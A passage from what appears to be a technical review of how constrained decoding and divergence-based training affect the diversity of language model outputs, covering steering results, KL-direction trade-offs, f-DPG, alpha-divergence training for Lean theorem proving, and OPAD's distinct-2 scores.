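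The table shows results for 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. The Vendi score uses the substrings that the sampled texts share to estimate how many completely different texts would be as varied as the sample.

| Pattern and measure | Mask alone | Mask with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Email: states visited | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Email: distinct-3 count | 10,172 | 10,333 |
| Email: Vendi score | 702 | 708 |
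| Colour: states visited | 17.0% | 62.5% |
| Colour: distinct-3 count | 1,295 | 2,039 |
| Colour: Vendi score | 98 | 170 |

For email addresses, steering reached almost every part of the pattern but barely changed the other two measures. The masked model already wrote many different names, but it put them in the same few kinds of address. Distinct-n did not capture this repetition because it counts character sequences without regard to the grammar.

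The structural variety was useful for testing software. Samples generated with steering exercised 59% of the code branches in a library that checks email addresses, compared with 46% for samples generated without it. For a colour library, the figures were 83% and 78%.

Steering reduced generation speed by about 11% on average. It also reduced fluency in the one test with ordinary prose, where the only rule was to avoid the word "bomb". Perplexity under a larger model rose from 55 to 138. Raising the temperature hurt fluency far more. With the mask alone at a temperature of 1.5, perplexity exceeded 55,000.

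### Training toward a target

A model can also be trained to satisfy a constraint, and the divergence minimized in training affects how varied its outputs are. Let t be the target distribution, such as a tilted or filtered version of the base model, and let π be the policy being trained. KL(π||t) and KL(t||π) rank policies differently when the policies don't match the target exactly, as is usually the case for trained networks.

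Suppose there are two good answers and one bad one. The target gives each good answer probability 0.495 and the bad one 0.01. A narrow policy gives the first good answer 0.98 and the other two answers 0.01 each. A broad policy gives each good answer 0.35 and the bad one 0.30.

| Divergence | Narrow policy | Broad policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL(π\|\|t) | 0.91 bits | 1.12 bits |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.28 bits | 0.14 bits |
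| KL(t\|\|π) | 2.30 bits | 0.45 bits |

KL(π||t) is lower for the narrow policy. It averages over what the policy writes, so frequent bad answers raise it a lot, while a good answer that the policy rarely writes has little weight. KL(t||π) averages over the target, so it rises sharply when the policy neglects one of the good answers. It is much lower for the broad policy, although 30% of that policy's answers are bad. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is also lower for the broad policy here, but by a smaller factor.

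*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG, a method that can train a model with any of these divergences. The main experiments used small versions of GPT-2. When the target favoured positive sentiment, minimising KL(π||t), which is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, produced the most positive text and the lowest entropy. Across the tasks the paper summarised, minimising KL(t||π) preserved more diversity but met the constraints less well, and minimising Jensen–Shannon divergence balanced the two.

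The theory does not explain every result. When the target required a particular word, training to minimise KL(t||π) left that divergence higher than training on the other divergences. Go and colleagues attribute this to noisy training signals, since a rare output that the target strongly favours can get a very large weight. In the same task with a tilted target, minimising KL(π||t) lowered entropy but did not significantly reduce the variety of the generated sentences by other measures.

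A hard constraint creates a further problem, because KL(π||t) is infinite for any network that gives invalid outputs some probability.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, work around this with α-divergences, a family that approaches KL(t||π) as α goes to 0 and KL(π||t) as α goes to 1. Their target is the base model restricted to correct answers, which is the exact conditional distribution with E as the set of answers that a verifier accepts. They prove that the divergence splits into two parts:

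D_α(π, t) = (1 − π(E)^α) / (α(1 − α)) + π(E)^α × D_α(π_E, t)

π(E) is the probability that the policy answers correctly, and π_E is the policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled. The first part of the formula penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises a poor spread of probability among the correct ones. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit unless every answer is correct, while the second stays finite. Training then rewards correctness almost exclusively, and little prevents the policy from repeating one correct answer. As α approaches 0, the formula becomes log(1/π(E)) + KL(t||π_E), so both parts matter.

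They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that proves mathematical theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The table gives pass@1, the chance that a single proof is correct, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 proofs is correct. The last column gives the entropy of the proof commands the model used for each problem. GRPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same problem.

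| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Entropy of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.06 bits |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.37 bits |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.84 bits |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.83 bits |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.38 bits |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.27 bits |

GRPO without a penalty made single attempts more reliable, but the base model solved more problems once each model had 16 attempts per problem. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, all 16 of the GRPO model's proofs were identical. With lower values of α, models kept more variety and solved more problems in 256 attempts, but they were less accurate on the first attempt.

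The trade-off is clear, but α = 0.25 has only a small advantage over the simpler remedy of GRPO with a strong KL penalty. At 256 attempts, it solved three more of the 200 test problems. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task, and low values of α needed a cap on large training weights to remain stable.

Filtering does not inherently reduce variety, because the target keeps the base model's odds between correct answers. Haldar and colleagues reach a related conclusion for f-GRPO, their method for pushing high-reward and low-reward replies apart. They prove that, with the standard choices of divergence and unlimited samples, each full update yields the reference model restricted to replies that scored above the previous policy's average. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, this is again the exact conditional distribution, whichever divergence the method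 uses. Differences in variety between real training runs must then come from finite samples, incomplete optimisation or the limits of the network.

### OPAD's distinct-2 scores

OPAD, the principle-guided decoder, also shifts the output distribution, though it does not train the model. Zhu and colleagues report a distinct-2 of 0.54 for its dialogue replies, compared with 0.53 for ordinary prompting, with or without the principle. For summaries, OPAD scored 0.53, while ordinary prompting scored 0.50 with the principle and 0.49 without it.

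These scores measure variety in the wording of replies to 400 different prompts, not variety across samples for the same prompt. The experiments used greedy decoding, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so the entropy over replies is zero for OPAD and both prompting baselines. The paper does not state whether the replies were pooled before scoring, but they probably were, since a distinct-1 of 0.17 would mean extreme repetition within a single reply. Much of a pooled score depends on the prompts, which were the same for every method. Best-of-16 scored 0.67 on dialogue, perhaps partly because it has to sample.

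Under OPAD's formula, sampled replies could become more or less varied. In the earlier three-token example, the entropy is 1.30 bits without the principle and 1.49 with it. OPAD raises it to 1.57 bits when β is 1, because the third token becomes about as likely as the first. When β is 0.5, the third token dominates and the entropy falls to 1.44 bits. As β approaches zero, the entropy also approaches zero.
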